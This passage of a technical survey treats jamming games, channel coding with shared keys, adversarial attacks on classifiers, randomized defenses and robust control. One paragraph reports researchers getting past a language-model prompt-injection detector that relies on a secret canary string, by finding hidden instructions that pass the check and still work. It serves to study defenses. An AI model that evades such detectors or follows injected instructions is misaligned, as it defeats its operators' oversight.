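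That jammer has to know how the transmitter groups its frequencies. Without repetition, this knowledge barely helps at low error rates, because a jammer who scatters tones at random does equally well. With repetition, it gives the jammer a real advantage for alphabets of four or more symbols. Levitt's ranking also leaves out jammers that listen to the signal and respond to it, such as repeaters.

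These results are weakest in assuming that the receiver knows which copies the jammer has hit. Hegde and colleagues call this "assuming away the problem", since most analyses leave out jammers who try to mislead the receiver about which ones were hit. If a jammer can make a spoiled copy look clean, the receiver can no longer rely on a single copy that looks clean.

### When the jammer has to move first

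In the calculations above, the jammer moves last. Engineers find the worst jammer for each number of copies, then choose the number with the mildest worst case. In *Strategies for FH/MFSK signaling with diversity in worst-case partial-band noise* (1985), Levitt reversed the order and got a different answer, so the earlier solution is not a saddle point.

Suppose the jammer must first commit to covering 75% of the band, and the transmitter then decides how many copies of each bit to send. If it sends 20, the probability that all of them land in the jammed part is only 0.3%, and with enough copies it can make the error rate arbitrarily small. A jammer who moves first must therefore cover the whole band. The transmitter's best reply is then to send each bit once, since splitting the energy only makes each copy harder to detect. At γ = 100, the resulting error rate is 10⁻²², while the bound for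 a jammer who moves last is 7 × 10⁻¹². Real jammers and transmitters can both adjust as they go, so neither order describes them fully.

### The mutual-information game

Error rates depend on the particular transmitter and receiver. To find the best any design could achieve, theorists use mutual information, which measures in bits how much can be learned about the transmitted signal from the received one. For a given type of interference, the highest achievable mutual information is the channel's capacity, the fastest rate at which a good enough error-correcting code can carry messages almost without error.

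Nelson Blachman treated communication under jamming as a game in 1957. In the version McEliece describes in *Communication in the Presence of Jamming* (1983), the transmitter chooses the distribution of its signals to maximise mutual information, and the jammer chooses the interference to minimise it. Because mutual information is concave in the transmitter's choice and convex in the jammer's, a generalised form of von Neumann's theorem guarantees a saddle point. McEliece also shows that neither side needs memory, so each can choose its signal at every moment without regard to earlier ones.

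In the standard case, the receiver gets the sum of a signal with average power P and jamming with average power N. At the saddle point, the signal and the jamming are both Gaussian, meaning that their amplitudes follow bell curves.

First, suppose the jamming is Gaussian. Mutual information equals the uncertainty of the received signal minus the uncertainty of the jamming, which is now fixed. The received signal has power P + N, and a Gaussian signal is the most uncertain of all signals with a given power. If the transmitter sends a Gaussian signal, the received signal is also Gaussian, so no other choice does better.

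Suppose the signal is Gaussian with power P and the jammer may use any interference of power N that is independent of it. The receiver can estimate the signal by multiplying what it receives by P/(P + N). The mean squared error of this estimate is PN/(P + N), whatever the jamming's distribution. The remaining uncertainty about the signal is therefore at most that of a Gaussian variable with that variance. Gaussian jamming reaches this limit, so no other jamming of the same power leaves more uncertainty about the signal.

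Garnaev (2012) calls the pair of strategies robust because any deviation hurts the side that makes it. The value of the game is ½log₂(1 + P/N) bits per sample, where P is the transmitter's power and N is the jammer's, so a transmitter with three times the jammer's power can send one bit per sample. The proof does not cover jammers who know the message or who send fake messages in the transmitter's code. *Mutual Information Games in Multi-user Channels with Correlated Jamming* deals with jammers who know something about the signal.

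Steady noise is the worst jamming here, while concentrated noise did much more damage to the frequency hopper, because the payoffs differ. When jamming is weak, the hopper's error rate grows faster than in proportion to the jamming power, so putting twice the power on half the hops causes more errors. But each additional unit of noise reduces capacity by less than the one before, so a jammer who leaves part of the band clean gives up more damage there than it gains elsewhere.

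Capacity figures apply to a transmitter that uses codes, which spread each piece of the message over many hops. *The Optimal Code Rate vs. a Partial Band Jammer* (McEliece and Stark, 1982) found that, for a simple channel that carries ones and zeros, either coding makes the jammer no worse than uniform background noise, or message bits make up 37.9% of the bits sent under the best code.

If some channels are already noisier than others, both sides have to decide how to divide their power. Fasoulakis, Traganitis and Ephremides (2018), in *Jamming in multiple independent Gaussian channels as a game*, prove that a saddle point exists where both use a rule called waterfilling. The jammer puts its power into the quietest channels until their noise reaches a common level. The transmitter then divides its power by the same rule, treating the jamming as part of the noise.

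For example, take three channels with noise powers of 1, 2 and 7, a jammer with a total power of 3 and a transmitter with a total power of 6. The jammer puts 2 units into the first channel and 1 into the second, which raises the noise power in both to 3. The transmitter puts 3 units into each of these two channels, and neither side uses the third. The transmitter can then send 1 bit per use of the three channels. If the jammer spread its power evenly, the transmitter could adapt and send about 1.17 bits, and without any jamming it could send 1.67.

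Saddle points can disappear when the receiver is imperfect. Hegde and colleagues study receivers that round the incoming signal to one of a few values. The receiver can choose the rounding thresholds at random to keep the jammer from exploiting them. Some versions of the game have a saddle point if the decoder, which reconstructs the message, knows the chosen thresholds; otherwise, the result may depend on who moves first. But the search for the worst jammer becomes manageable. With 2 possible signals and 4 rounded values, for instance, a jammer facing a given design never needs more than 8 power levels.

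### Attack budgets in tests of learned systems

Tests of image classifiers usually set the same limit on changes to every input, such as a maximum change per pixel. If a real attacker instead has a total budget for all inputs, there is reason to let the simulated attacker divide it freely among them, just as a partial-band jammer concentrates its power on part of the band.

In the bell-curve example from the previous section, an attacker who can move every input by at most 0.5 raises the error from 16% to 31%. If the limit of 0.5 applies only to the average distance moved over all inputs, the attacker can raise the error to about 74%. It leaves alone the inputs that the classifier already gets wrong and those too far from the boundary, and moves the rest, which lie within about 1.65 of the boundary, just far enough to cross it. The 74% figure assumes that the classifier stays fixed, because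 a defender who noticed the attack could reverse every answer. The attacker also has an advantage over the jammer, because it sees each input before deciding how far to move it.

A shared budget is realistic only for some resources. People judge each photograph on its own, so a limit per image makes sense for visible changes. Queries are more like a jammer's transmitting power, because the attacker can divide them unevenly. Suppose an attacker can make 100,000 queries, has 1,000 images to disguise, and needs about 1,000 queries for each success. If the attacker spreads the queries evenly, each image gets 100 and the attack may fail on all of them, but concentrating the queries on 100 images would disguise about 100. A test that caps queries per image would miss this strategy.

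The two fields meet directly in learned radio classifiers, neural networks that identify a signal's modulation, the way the transmitter encoded data in the radio wave. The attacker's budget here is transmitting power. Meysam Sadeghi and Erik Larsson showed in 2018 that very weak interference, computed from the network itself, greatly reduced such a classifier's accuracy and did much more damage than conventional jamming. For a linear score, the square-root rule from the first section gives a rough estimate of the advantage. The benchmark they used represents each signal by 256 numbers, so interference in the worst direction moves the score 16 times as far as typical noise of the same power. A noise jammer would need 256 times the power, or 24 dB more, to have the same effect.

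This advantage depends on the form the interference has when it reaches the receiver. Brian Kim, Yalin Sagduyu and colleagues found in 2020 that such attacks fail if the attacker ignores how the radio channel alters the interference along the way, but work once the attacker accounts for it. An attacker over the air therefore has to know something about the path to the receiver as well as about the network.

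## Secret randomness shared by sender and receiver

Besides adding noise, a jammer who knows the message can cancel the signal by transmitting its exact opposite. The sender and receiver can prevent this by sharing a random draw that the jammer doesn't know. In the spam-filter game, a single defender had to hide a random draw from the spammer. Here the two defenders, the sender and receiver, are in different places, so it matters whether both know the draw.

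### One secret coin

*A Complete Characterization of Minimax and Maximin Encoder-Decoder Policies for Communication Channels* (Basar and Wu, 1985) studies a channel with a jammer, where the message is a single number u drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The transmitter turns u into a signal x with average power at most c². The jammer, who knows u, adds a signal y with average power at most k², and the channel adds noise w with variance φ. The receiver gets z = x + y + w and estimates u, and the loss is the mean squared error. A receiver can get an error of 1 by ignoring z and always guessing 0, so a jammer who raises the error to 1 has made the received signal useless.

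Take c = k = 1 and φ = 0.1. If the transmitter always sends u, the jammer sends −u, the receiver hears only noise, and the error is 1. No other fixed encoder does better. But suppose the jammer has to commit first. If its signal tends to have the opposite sign to u, the transmitter can send −u, and the jamming then strengthens the signal. The best the jammer can do is to send noise unrelated to u, which gives an error of

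(k² + φ)/(c² + k² + φ) = 1.1/2.1 ≈ 0.52.

The minimax value is 1 and the maximin value is 0.52, so there is no saddle point.

Suppose the transmitter and receiver share a fair coin toss for each number. The transmitter sends u on heads and −u on tails. The receiver divides z by 2.1 and, on tails, reverses the sign. If the jammer keeps sending −u, it cancels the signal on heads, and the error is about 1.02. On tails it doubles the signal, and the error is about 0.025, so the average is 0.52. The effects of any correlation between the jamming and the message cancel when averaged over heads and tails, so the jammer can change the average error only through its power. Basar and Wu prove that these strategies form a saddle point.

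The coin has to be fair. If heads comes up 60% of the time and the receiver decodes the same way, a jammer who sends −u raises the error to 0.62.

| Jammer's power k² (with c = 1, φ = 0.1) | Error with a fixed encoder | Error with a shared coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.52 |

The coin matters less against a weak jammer because the receiver can instead estimate u as z/c, which gives an error of (k² + φ)/c² however the jammer uses its power.

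The receiver must know how the coin landed. If only the transmitter knows, the jammer can add independent noise so that every received value is as likely to come from u as from −u. The receiver's best guess is then 0, and the error is 1 again. The jammer must also not see the transmitted signal. If it did, it could send the opposite signal, and the coin would be useless.

The scheme uses one secret bit for each number sent. Basar and Wu first describe a side channel that carries this bit from transmitter to receiver. They credit a referee with the point that a third party could supply the bits to both, since the bits do not depend on the message. Practical anti-jamming systems work in much the same way. In a spread-spectrum radio, for example, the shared key is the secret spreading pattern.

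### Arbitrarily varying channels

David Blackwell, Leo Breiman and Aram Thomasian introduced a more general model in 1960, the arbitrarily varying channel. Its behaviour depends on a state s that can change with every symbol, and the sender and receiver don't know how likely each state is. W(y|x, s) is the probability that the receiver gets y when the sender transmits x and the state is s. We can think of this as a jammer choosing the whole sequence of states, where the jammer knows the code but does not hear the transmission.

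A fixed code assigns each message a sequence of n symbols, called its codeword, and gives the receiver a rule for decoding. *A Study on Arbitrarily Varying Channels with Causal Side Information* (Pereg and Steinberg, 2018) defines a random code as a collection of fixed codes with a probability for each. The sender and receiver use the same randomly drawn code. The jammer knows the collection and the probabilities but not which code was drawn, in line with Kerckhoffs's principle that only the key should need to be secret. Capacity is defined as before, except that the error, averaged over all messages, must be small for every sequence of states.

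Blackwell, Breiman and Thomasian proved that the capacity with random codes is the saddle-point value of a mutual-information game. The game is like the one in the previous section, except that the jammer chooses a distribution over states.

For example, suppose the sender transmits X and the jammer transmits S, each either 0 or 1, and the receiver gets the sum, Y = X + S. A sum of 0 or 2 reveals both numbers, but if the sum is 1, the receiver can't tell who sent the 1. If the sender and jammer each choose 0 or 1 with equal probability, the receiver learns the sender's bit half of the time, so the mutual information is half a bit. Neither can do better by changing only their own probabilities, so the capacity with random codes is half a bit per symbol.

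A simple random code shows how the key achieves this. The sender and receiver share n random bits, and the sender flips each bit of the codeword for which the key has a 1. The transmitted sequence then looks to the jammer like n coin tosses, whatever the message is. Each of the jammer's symbols differs from the sender's with probability one half, independently of the others, so the jammer can only erase about half of the symbols at random. The receiver undoes the flips on the remaining symbols and uses an ordinary error-correcting code to recover the erased ones.

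### Imitating a codeword

Without a key, the capacity of this channel is zero, because the jammer can choose a message at random, look up its codeword and send it. If the sender transmits 0110 and the jammer transmits 1010, the receiver gets their sum, 1120, and would get the same result if the two codewords were swapped. With N equally likely messages, the jammer's message differs from the sender's with probability 1 − 1/N, and the receiver then picks the right one at most half of the time. The error probability is therefore at least one quarter for any code with two or more messages, however long its codewords are.

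A channel is symmetrizable if a jammer can imitate the sender in this way. Formally, there must be a rule J(s|x), which gives the probability of choosing state s when imitating symbol x, such that for all symbols x₁ and x₂ and every output y,

Σₛ W(y|x₁, s) J(s|x₂) = Σₛ W(y|x₂, s) J(s|x₁).

On the left, the sender transmits x₁ while the jammer imitates x₂. On the right, the sender transmits x₂ while the jammer imitates x₁. If the outputs have the same distribution in both cases, the receiver can't tell which symbol came from the sender. For Y = X + S, the jammer imitates x by sending s = x.

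Blackwell and colleagues already knew that a channel could have zero capacity with fixed codes but positive capacity with random codes. Ahlswede (1978), in *Elimination of Correlation in Random Codes for Arbitrarily Varying Channels*, proved that if the jammer's choice of states is unrestricted, the capacity with fixed codes is either zero or equal to the capacity with random codes.

The proof starts from a good random code, which may choose among an enormous number of codes, and samples n² codes from it. For any one sequence of states, the chance that the sample's average error exceeds a chosen level λ is at most about e^(−λn²) when n is large. The number of state sequences grows only exponentially in n. With n = 1,000, two possible states and λ = 0.01, there are about 10³⁰¹ sequences, and the chance of failure on each is at most about 10⁻⁴³⁴³. Some sample of n² codes must therefore work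 against all of them. The shared key then needs only 2 log₂ n bits, or about 20 for n = 1,000, compared with 1,000 for the flipping scheme.

If a fixed code can get any information through at all, the sender can use it to announce which of the n² codes comes next. The announcement takes a vanishing share of the transmission, and the message follows at the full rate. This works because the jammer has to choose all its states without listening, so the announcement doesn't need to be secret in the usual sense.

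Imre Csiszár and Prakash Narayan completed the result in *The Capacity of the Arbitrarily Varying Channel Revisited* (1988), where they proved that the capacity with fixed codes is zero exactly when the channel is symmetrizable.

As a result, two channels can carry more together than the sum of what each carries alone. Pereg and Steinberg (2019), in *The Arbitrarily Varying Channel with Colored Gaussian Noise*, credit Schaefer and colleagues with demonstrating this. Suppose a slow link that the jammer can't access runs alongside the channel Y = X + S. If the link delivers the 20-bit key in the time the channel takes to carry 1,000 symbols, the channel, useless by itself, can carry nearly 500 bits.

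A jammer who sees the whole codeword before choosing the states is more dangerous. Sarwate (2008), in *Robust and adaptive communication under uncertain interference*, calls this kind of interference "nosy noise". A key whose length grows like log n is still enough to reach capacity, but the capacity may be lower. For Y = X + S, it is zero even with a key, because the jammer can send the opposite of each bit the sender sends, so the receiver always gets 1.

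### Limits on the jammer's power

A jammer with limited power may be unable to imitate the sender. Suppose that in the channel Y = X + S, the jammer can send a 1 in at most 80% of the positions. The sender can then prevent imitation by using codewords in which slightly more than 80% of the symbols are 1s. Such codewords carry less information, and Csiszár and Narayan's formula gives a capacity of about 0.35 bits per symbol without a shared key. With a key the capacity is still 0.5, so Ahlswede's all-or-nothing rule no longer holds. If the jammer can send 1s in at most half of the positions, the key does not change the capacity.

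The change is abrupt for the radio channel of the previous section. With Gaussian background noise of power σ², the channel's capacity with a shared key is ½ log₂(1 + P/(N + σ²)), where P is again the sender's power and N the jammer's. Pereg and Steinberg report that without a key, the capacity is the same if N is less than P, but zero otherwise. With P = 10 and σ² = 1, a jammer with power 9.9 leaves a capacity of 0.47 bits with or without a key. If the jammer's power rises to 10.1, the capacity with a key falls to 0.46 bits, but the capacity without one falls to zero because the jammer now has enough power to transmit a fake message in the sender's own code.

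### Private coins

Giving the sender private randomness is easier than giving the sender and receiver a shared secret key. In *Codes for Adversaries*, Dey, Jaggi and colleagues (2024) distinguish privately randomised codes, where only the sender knows the randomness, from fully randomised codes, where the receiver knows it too. They describe fully randomised codes as significantly more powerful.

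Ahlswede proved that a private coin, seen only by the sender, does not increase the capacity of an arbitrarily varying channel with unrestricted states when error is averaged over messages. If the channel is symmetrizable, the coin doesn't help because the jammer can toss its own and run the same random encoder on a fake message, and the receiver still can't tell the fake message from the real one. A private coin can help if the error must be small for every message, because it prevents the jammer from targeting a particular codeword.

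Shared randomness can also help when the jammer has to choose one state and keep it for the whole transmission. In the game that Jose and Kulkarni analyse, suppose there are two states, and the rate is too high for one code to work in both but low enough for a separate code to work in each. A sender who chooses at random between the two codes gets through about half of the time, whichever state the jammer has picked.

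### Randomised and keyed classifiers

Many researchers have tried to protect classifiers with randomness. Cihang Xie and colleagues proposed resizing each image to a random size and placing it at a random position in a slightly larger frame, which gives 12,528 possible patterns. Under the strongest attack they tried, the classifier was still right on 32.8% of the images it had originally classified correctly. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner reduced that to zero. They changed each pixel by at most 0.031 and counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

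At each step, their attack drew many patterns, calculated for each one which change to the image would raise the loss fastest, and moved the image in the average of those directions. An attacker who does this is looking for the best response to a mixed strategy, which requires knowing the probability of each pattern but not which one the defender will use.

A linear score shows why averaging works so well. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels and each draw produces a score with weights w + v, where w is the same every time, v points in a fresh random direction, and both have length 1. A change of length ε designed for one draw moves the score under another draw by about 0.71ε. A change of the same length designed for the average of 30 draws moves it by about 0.98ε. An attacker who knew the draw in advance could move it by 1.41ε, so secrecy reduces the effect by less than a third when the attacker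 averages.

In Basar and Wu's game, by contrast, the jammer gains nothing by averaging, because u and −u average to zero. Randomised classifiers can't cancel out like this, because they must all give the right answer on ordinary images and so have a lot in common. In a related result from 2022, Yue Gao and colleagues found that training a network to give steadier answers under its own random processing made it less robust to attack.

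Private randomness also helps an attacker who can retry. If an image fools the classifier in 10% of draws, an attacker who submits it 22 times has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Keane Lucas and colleagues raised this problem in 2023 and recommended that defenders avoid randomness where they can. Noisy results also make a weak defence harder to recognise.

Keyed defences instead keep one secret for a long time, so an attacker gains nothing by submitting the same image repeatedly. The defender transforms every image with the key, both in training and in use. In 2019 Olga Taran and colleagues proposed splitting an image into frequency components and flipping the signs of some of them according to a secret key. The key resembles Basar and Wu's coin, which the transmitter applies before the jammer acts and which therefore changes only the signal. But the classifier applies its key to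 an image that already contains the attack, so the key changes the attack as well.

A key of this kind gives a linear classifier no protection. Suppose the key flips the signs of some pixels. Standard training on the flipped images produces the same weights as training without the key, except that the weights for those pixels also have their signs flipped. The flips cancel in the score, so every image, attacked or not, gets the score it would have had without the key. An attacker can therefore train an ordinary classifier on similar data and use its weights to design the attack. Neural networks are less symmetrical, so a key can make such attacks transfer less reliably. But in 2022 Andrei Rusu and colleagues broke an earlier keyed defence without its key, by learning an approximation that bypassed the secret transformation. Their own keyed defence resisted the same attack, though they offered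 no proof that it would resist others.

Newer randomised defences have had similar problems. Diffusion purification adds random noise to an image, then uses a generative model to remove the noise and, ideally, the attack. In 2025 Andre Kassis, Urs Hengartner and Yaoliang Yu traced its good results partly to incorrect gradients and partly to tests that tried each attacked image only once. When they corrected both, most of the robustness disappeared.

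Some defences for language models also rely on a secret. One asks a detector model to repeat a secret random string while it reads an untrusted document, and raises an alarm if instructions hidden in the document stop the model from repeating the string. In October 2025 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got past this defence by searching for hidden instructions that passed the check and still worked.

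Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, has held up better. NIST's current taxonomy lists it among three classes of defence that have proved resilient to evasion. Its guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the classifier and the distribution of the noise, so it does not depend on a secret.

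## The worst-case disturbance in feedback control

Engineers began to treat wind as an opponent after learning that controllers tuned for average conditions could fail when the real machine differed slightly from the model used to design them. Unlike an attacker in cryptography, wind cannot learn a secret key, so an aircraft designer has nothing to hide from it.

### The controller that is best on average

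A feedback controller, such as an autopilot, can correct for unforeseen disturbances, but a correction that is too strong or too late makes the error grow. A system is stable if errors die out once the disturbances stop.

The standard design of the 1960s and 1970s was the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller. It assumes a linear system, a quadratic cost (for example, squared deviation plus squared control effort) and Gaussian noise of known strength. A Kalman filter estimates the machine's state from a model of the machine and noisy measurements. A linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) then multiplies the estimate by fixed gains to get the control signal. Under these assumptions, no other controller has a lower average cost.

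If the sensors measure the whole state exactly, the engineer can leave out the filter. The regulator then has a guaranteed stability margin: the system stays stable as long as the actuator has more than half the strength that the model assumes. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that the full LQG controller, which includes the filter, has no guaranteed margin.

### Doyle's counterexample

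Doyle's system has two state variables, which change over time according to

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w,

dx₂/dt = x₂ + mu + w.

Here u is the control signal, w is noise of intensity σ, and m is the actuator's real strength, which is set to 1 in the model. Without control, x₁ and x₂ both grow exponentially. A single sensor measures x₁, with noise of intensity 1, and the cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u².

The regulator adds the two estimates and multiplies the sum by −f, where f = 2 + √(4 + q). The filter compares the measured x₁ with its prediction and corrects both estimates at a rate of d times the difference, where d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

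The system is stable only if every coefficient of a certain fourth-degree polynomial is positive. Two of the coefficients depend on m:

d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df and 1 + (1 − m)df.

If q = σ = 60, then f = d = 10 and the second coefficient is 1 + 100(1 − m). It becomes negative when m exceeds 1.01, so an actuator just over 1% stronger than expected makes the system unstable. The first coefficient is 16 + 200(m − 1), so an actuator more than 8% too weak also makes it unstable. Larger values of q and σ shrink the upper margin towards zero. With q = σ = 9,996, an actuator 0.01% too strong is enough to make the system unstable.

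The trouble comes from the filter, which doesn't measure x₂ and estimates it partly from the commands sent to the actuator, on the assumption that the actuator responds as modeled. If the actuator is stronger than modeled, the estimate is wrong, and the loop multiplies the error by df. Doyle pointed out that engineers often raised q or σ as an informal way to make a design less sensitive, but in this example raising either one makes the design more fragile.

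The example is somewhat special because the same noise drives both variables. If the noise enters only where the control does, an engineer can recover most of the regulator's margin by designing the filter for far more noise than there is. Doyle suggested fictitious noise of this sort as a remedy, but the engineer still has to check each design separately.

A stability margin, even a good one, does not measure how large deviations become before they die away. *Worst-Case Finite-Horizon Analysis of Perturbed LQR via Performance Estimation Problem* (2026) gives an example in which the most harmful modelling error does not change the system's poles, the numbers that determine how fast deviations decay. The error raises the cost by strengthening the influence of one state variable on the other.

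### From pursuit games to worst-case gain

Rufus Isaacs had already studied differential games at the RAND Corporation in the early 1950s. In these games, two players continuously steer a moving system. A typical example is a missile chasing an aircraft. Isaacs solved such games backwards, finding the value of each position by assuming that both players would play well from there on.

In the 1960s Hans Witsenhausen replaced the enemy with an unknown but bounded disturbance. He rated each control law by the worst result that any permitted disturbance could cause, and looked for the law whose worst result was least bad. Bertsekas and Rhodes (1973), in *Sufficiently informative functions and the minimax feedback control of uncertain dynamic systems*, assumed only that the uncertain quantities lie in given sets, and assigned them no probabilities. They turned the design into a sequence of minimax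 problems and proposed solving it by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step as Isaacs did.

George Zames (1981) proposed measuring a feedback design by the most it can amplify any disturbance of limited energy, where a signal's energy is the sum of its squared values over time. This worst-case gain, called the H-infinity norm, is the square root of the largest ratio of output energy to disturbance energy. The output here is everything the engineer wants to keep small. For a linear system with one disturbance and one output, the norm equals the most the system amplifies a steady sine wave, across all frequencies.

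In 1989 Doyle, Keith Glover, Pramod Khargonekar and Bruce Francis showed how to compute controllers that keep the worst-case gain below a chosen level γ. The calculation involves solving two Riccati equations, the type of matrix equation that engineers already solved for LQG. Tamer Başar, who had analysed the jamming game with the secret coin, wrote a 1991 book with Pierre Bernhard that derived the same theory from a dynamic game.

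### Why γ cannot be too small

In this game, an opponent chooses the disturbance to maximise

output energy − γ² × disturbance energy,

and the controller minimises the same quantity. The opponent therefore pays γ² for each unit of energy. A system that starts at rest and receives no disturbance gives a payoff of zero. If the controller can prevent the opponent from doing better than zero, the output energy never exceeds γ² times the disturbance energy, and the worst-case gain is at most γ.

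Reducing γ lowers the penalty γ²w² on the opponent's disturbance w, and below a critical value of γ no controller can keep the total cost minus the penalty bounded. Take the system x′ = x + u + w, where x is the present deviation, x′ is the next one and u is the controller's input, with a cost of x² + u² at each step. Let Px² be the lowest future cost, minus the penalties, that the controller can guarantee from deviation x. At the final step only x² remains to be counted, so P = 1. For an earlier step, the opponent's best choice of w replaces the following step's P with M = γ²P/(γ² − P). The controller's best choice of u then makes the new P equal to 1 + M/(1 + M).

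If γ² = 1.9, then P is 1 at the end, about 1.68 one step earlier and about 1.94 two steps earlier. At that point, a push of size w adds about 1.94w² to the opponent's payoff and incurs a penalty of only 1.9w², so the opponent can increase its net gain without limit by pushing harder. If γ² = 2, P rises through 1.67, 1.91 and 1.98 towards 2 but never passes it, so 2 is the critical value of γ².

Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022) give the general condition in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*. The matrix P that solves the game's Riccati equation must be smaller than γ² times the identity matrix, which makes the payoff convex in the control and concave in the disturbance, so the game has a saddle point. The worst-case disturbance also has an exact formula, which Lee and colleagues note is rare in adversarial machine learning.

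### Two controllers for one system

For the same system, the feedback with the lowest average cost is u = −0.618x, which leaves x′ = 0.382x + w. If the pushes are random and independent, with mean zero and mean square 1, the average of x² is 1/(1 − 0.382²) ≈ 1.17. The cost at each step is x² + u² = (1 + 0.618²)x² = 1.382x², so the average cost is 1.618 per step.

If w is instead 1 at every step, x settles at 1/0.618 = 1.618, and the cost is 1.382 × 1.618² = 3.618 per step. No disturbance causes a higher cost per unit of energy, so the squared worst-case gain is 3.618.

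The worst-case-optimal feedback is u = −x. It cancels the whole deviation in one step, so the next deviation is x′ = w. Each disturbance w adds w² to the cost through the deviation it causes and another w² through the correction, regardless of earlier disturbances. The mean cost and the squared worst-case gain are both 2.

| Pushes with an average square of 1 | Cost per step with u = −0.618x | Cost per step with u = −x |
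|---|---|---|
| The same push every time | 3.618 | 2 |
| Independent random pushes | 1.618 | 2 |
| Pushes of 1 and −1 in turn | 0.724 | 2 |

### The objection that nature is not malicious

An engineer might reasonably object that wind is not adversarial. With the cautious controller, the cost function is 24% higher under random pushes and almost three times as high under alternating pushes. In *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that H-infinity controllers "tend to be overly conservative in practice".

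But the worst case in this example is a constant push, which could come from a steady crosswind or a badly calibrated actuator rather than a malicious opponent.

Morimoto and Doya (2005) point out in *Robust Reinforcement Learning* that an error in the model acts like a disturbance that depends on the state of the machine. It can therefore be strongly correlated over time, and the usual assumption of Gaussian noise may be wrong. Suppose the true system is x′ = 1.5x + u + w, but the engineer's model is still x′ = x + u + w. The missing 0.5x always pushes the machine further from zero. Under independent random pushes, the average-optimal controller now has a cost of 6.2 per step and the cautious one 2.7.

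This reply depends on the size and direction of the error. If the true coefficient is 1.2, the two controllers have about the same cost, but if it is 0.8, the average-optimal one has a cost of 1.4 and the cautious one 2.1. An engineer with a good model and truly random disturbances therefore has little reason to choose u = −x.

### Between the average and the worst case

The engineer can also choose a compromise by setting γ² above its critical value. The figures below come from solving the game for the same system. The last row gives the limit as γ² approaches 2.

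| γ² | Feedback | Mean cost | Squared worst-case gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opponent | −0.618x | 1.618 | 3.62 |
| 10 | −0.667x | 1.625 | 3.25 |
| 4 | −0.758x | 1.67 | 2.74 |
| 3 | −0.823x | 1.73 | 2.48 |
| 2 | −x | 2 | 2 |

The first part of the protection adds little to the mean cost. At γ² = 10, the squared gain falls by 10% while the mean cost rises by 0.4%. Lee and colleagues (2022) showed that this holds in general, with the extra mean cost shrinking like 1/γ⁴ when γ is large. This is because the feedback changes roughly in proportion to 1/γ², and the mean cost near its minimum rises with the square of that change.

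Their opponent adds pushes of limited average power to random noise. For each limit, an algorithm searches for the γ at which the opponent's best pushes use exactly that much power. Robustness sacrifices little performance when the controller can easily steer every part of the state, and a lot when disturbances can. The 2023 paper extends the method to controllers that have only noisy measurements. In its simulations, the trade-off was worse for a machine that was both hard to steer and hard to observe than for one with only one of those problems.

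Lee and colleagues also tried the mixed design on a simplified model of a Boeing 747. Under purely random noise, the average-optimal controller did best and the mixed design came close. When the noise also had a slowly drifting mean, the mixed design beat the average-optimal controller, the H-infinity controller and an older compromise between those two. This is evidence for the correlated-disturbance argument, because nobody had chosen the drift to harm a particular controller.

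Another compromise keeps the noise random but lets the opponent choose its distribution from those close to the recorded data. Martin and Belgioioso (2026), in *The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control*, measure closeness by how far one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. They prove that, for small permitted distances, the extra cost compared with knowing the true distribution grows at most in proportion to the distance.

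However, their bound on the data required to reach a tolerance of ε is discouraging, because the number of samples is proportional to 1/ε^d, where d is the total number of noise values over the whole run. For ten steps with two state variables and one sensor, d is 30, so halving the tolerance multiplies the number of samples by about a billion. That many samples are sufficient, but the bound does not show that a controller needs them all.

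Sometimes the disturbance comes from other people or machines whose behaviour is partly predictable. In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Control* (2026), each player prepares for an imagined opponent who controls everyone else. The opponent incurs a penalty weighted by s for the size of its actions and another weighted by m for departing from the others' predicted actions. With m = 0, the player faces the H-infinity game. As m grows, the opponent has to stay closer to the predictions, until the player is giving the best response to them. If m is three times s, the action with the lowest total penalty is three quarters of the predicted one.

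### Learning to withstand a disturber

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which action to take in each state to collect as much reward as possible. It often practises in a simulator, whose physics never quite matches the real world. Morimoto and Doya introduced the H-infinity game into this setting, first at a conference in 2000 and then in a 2005 article. A "disturber" learns to push the machine while an "actor" learns to control it. The total reward includes γ² times the energy of the pushes, so the disturber gains from a push only if the push does enough damage. As in control theory, the problem has no solution if γ is too small.

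Near the upright position, where a pendulum's physics is almost linear, the program learned nearly the same feedback as the H-infinity equations give. Morimoto and Doya then gave it the nonlinear task of swinging the pendulum up from below. They trained it with a weight of 1 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.01, and tested it with 3 kg and 0.3. The robust controller still succeeded, while an ordinary learned controller failed. With the original weight and friction, the ordinary controller needed fewer swings than the robust one.

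Lerrel Pinto and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks in 2017. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, one network controls a simulated body, such as a walking or hopping robot, and another applies forces to parts of it, such as the feet. Training alternates between the two, with one network fixed while the other learns. The resulting controllers coped better with changes in mass and friction, and on four tasks they also earned more reward when there was no disturbance. This differs from the linear theory, in which protection against the worst case always worsens average performance. Ordinary training had probably not found the best controller, so training against an adversary could improve ordinary performance as well as robustness.

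The opponent in this method can apply any force up to a fixed limit without penalty. Pinto and colleagues found that very strong forces made learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong opponent could always prevent the robot from doing its task. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, therefore train both sides on the ratio of total cost to the total squared size of the disturbance. In a linear system that starts at rest, doubling every force quadruples both quantities, so the opponent can't raise the ratio just by scaling up its forces.

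On a simulated double pendulum, Lee and Lee's method had the lowest cost of those compared at every force level, including one beyond the training range. Its lead was smaller on an easier single pendulum. Although the ratio resembles the squared worst-case gain, they state that it provides no formal H-infinity guarantee. The ratio measures the damage done by one learned opponent, and a different opponent might do more damage.

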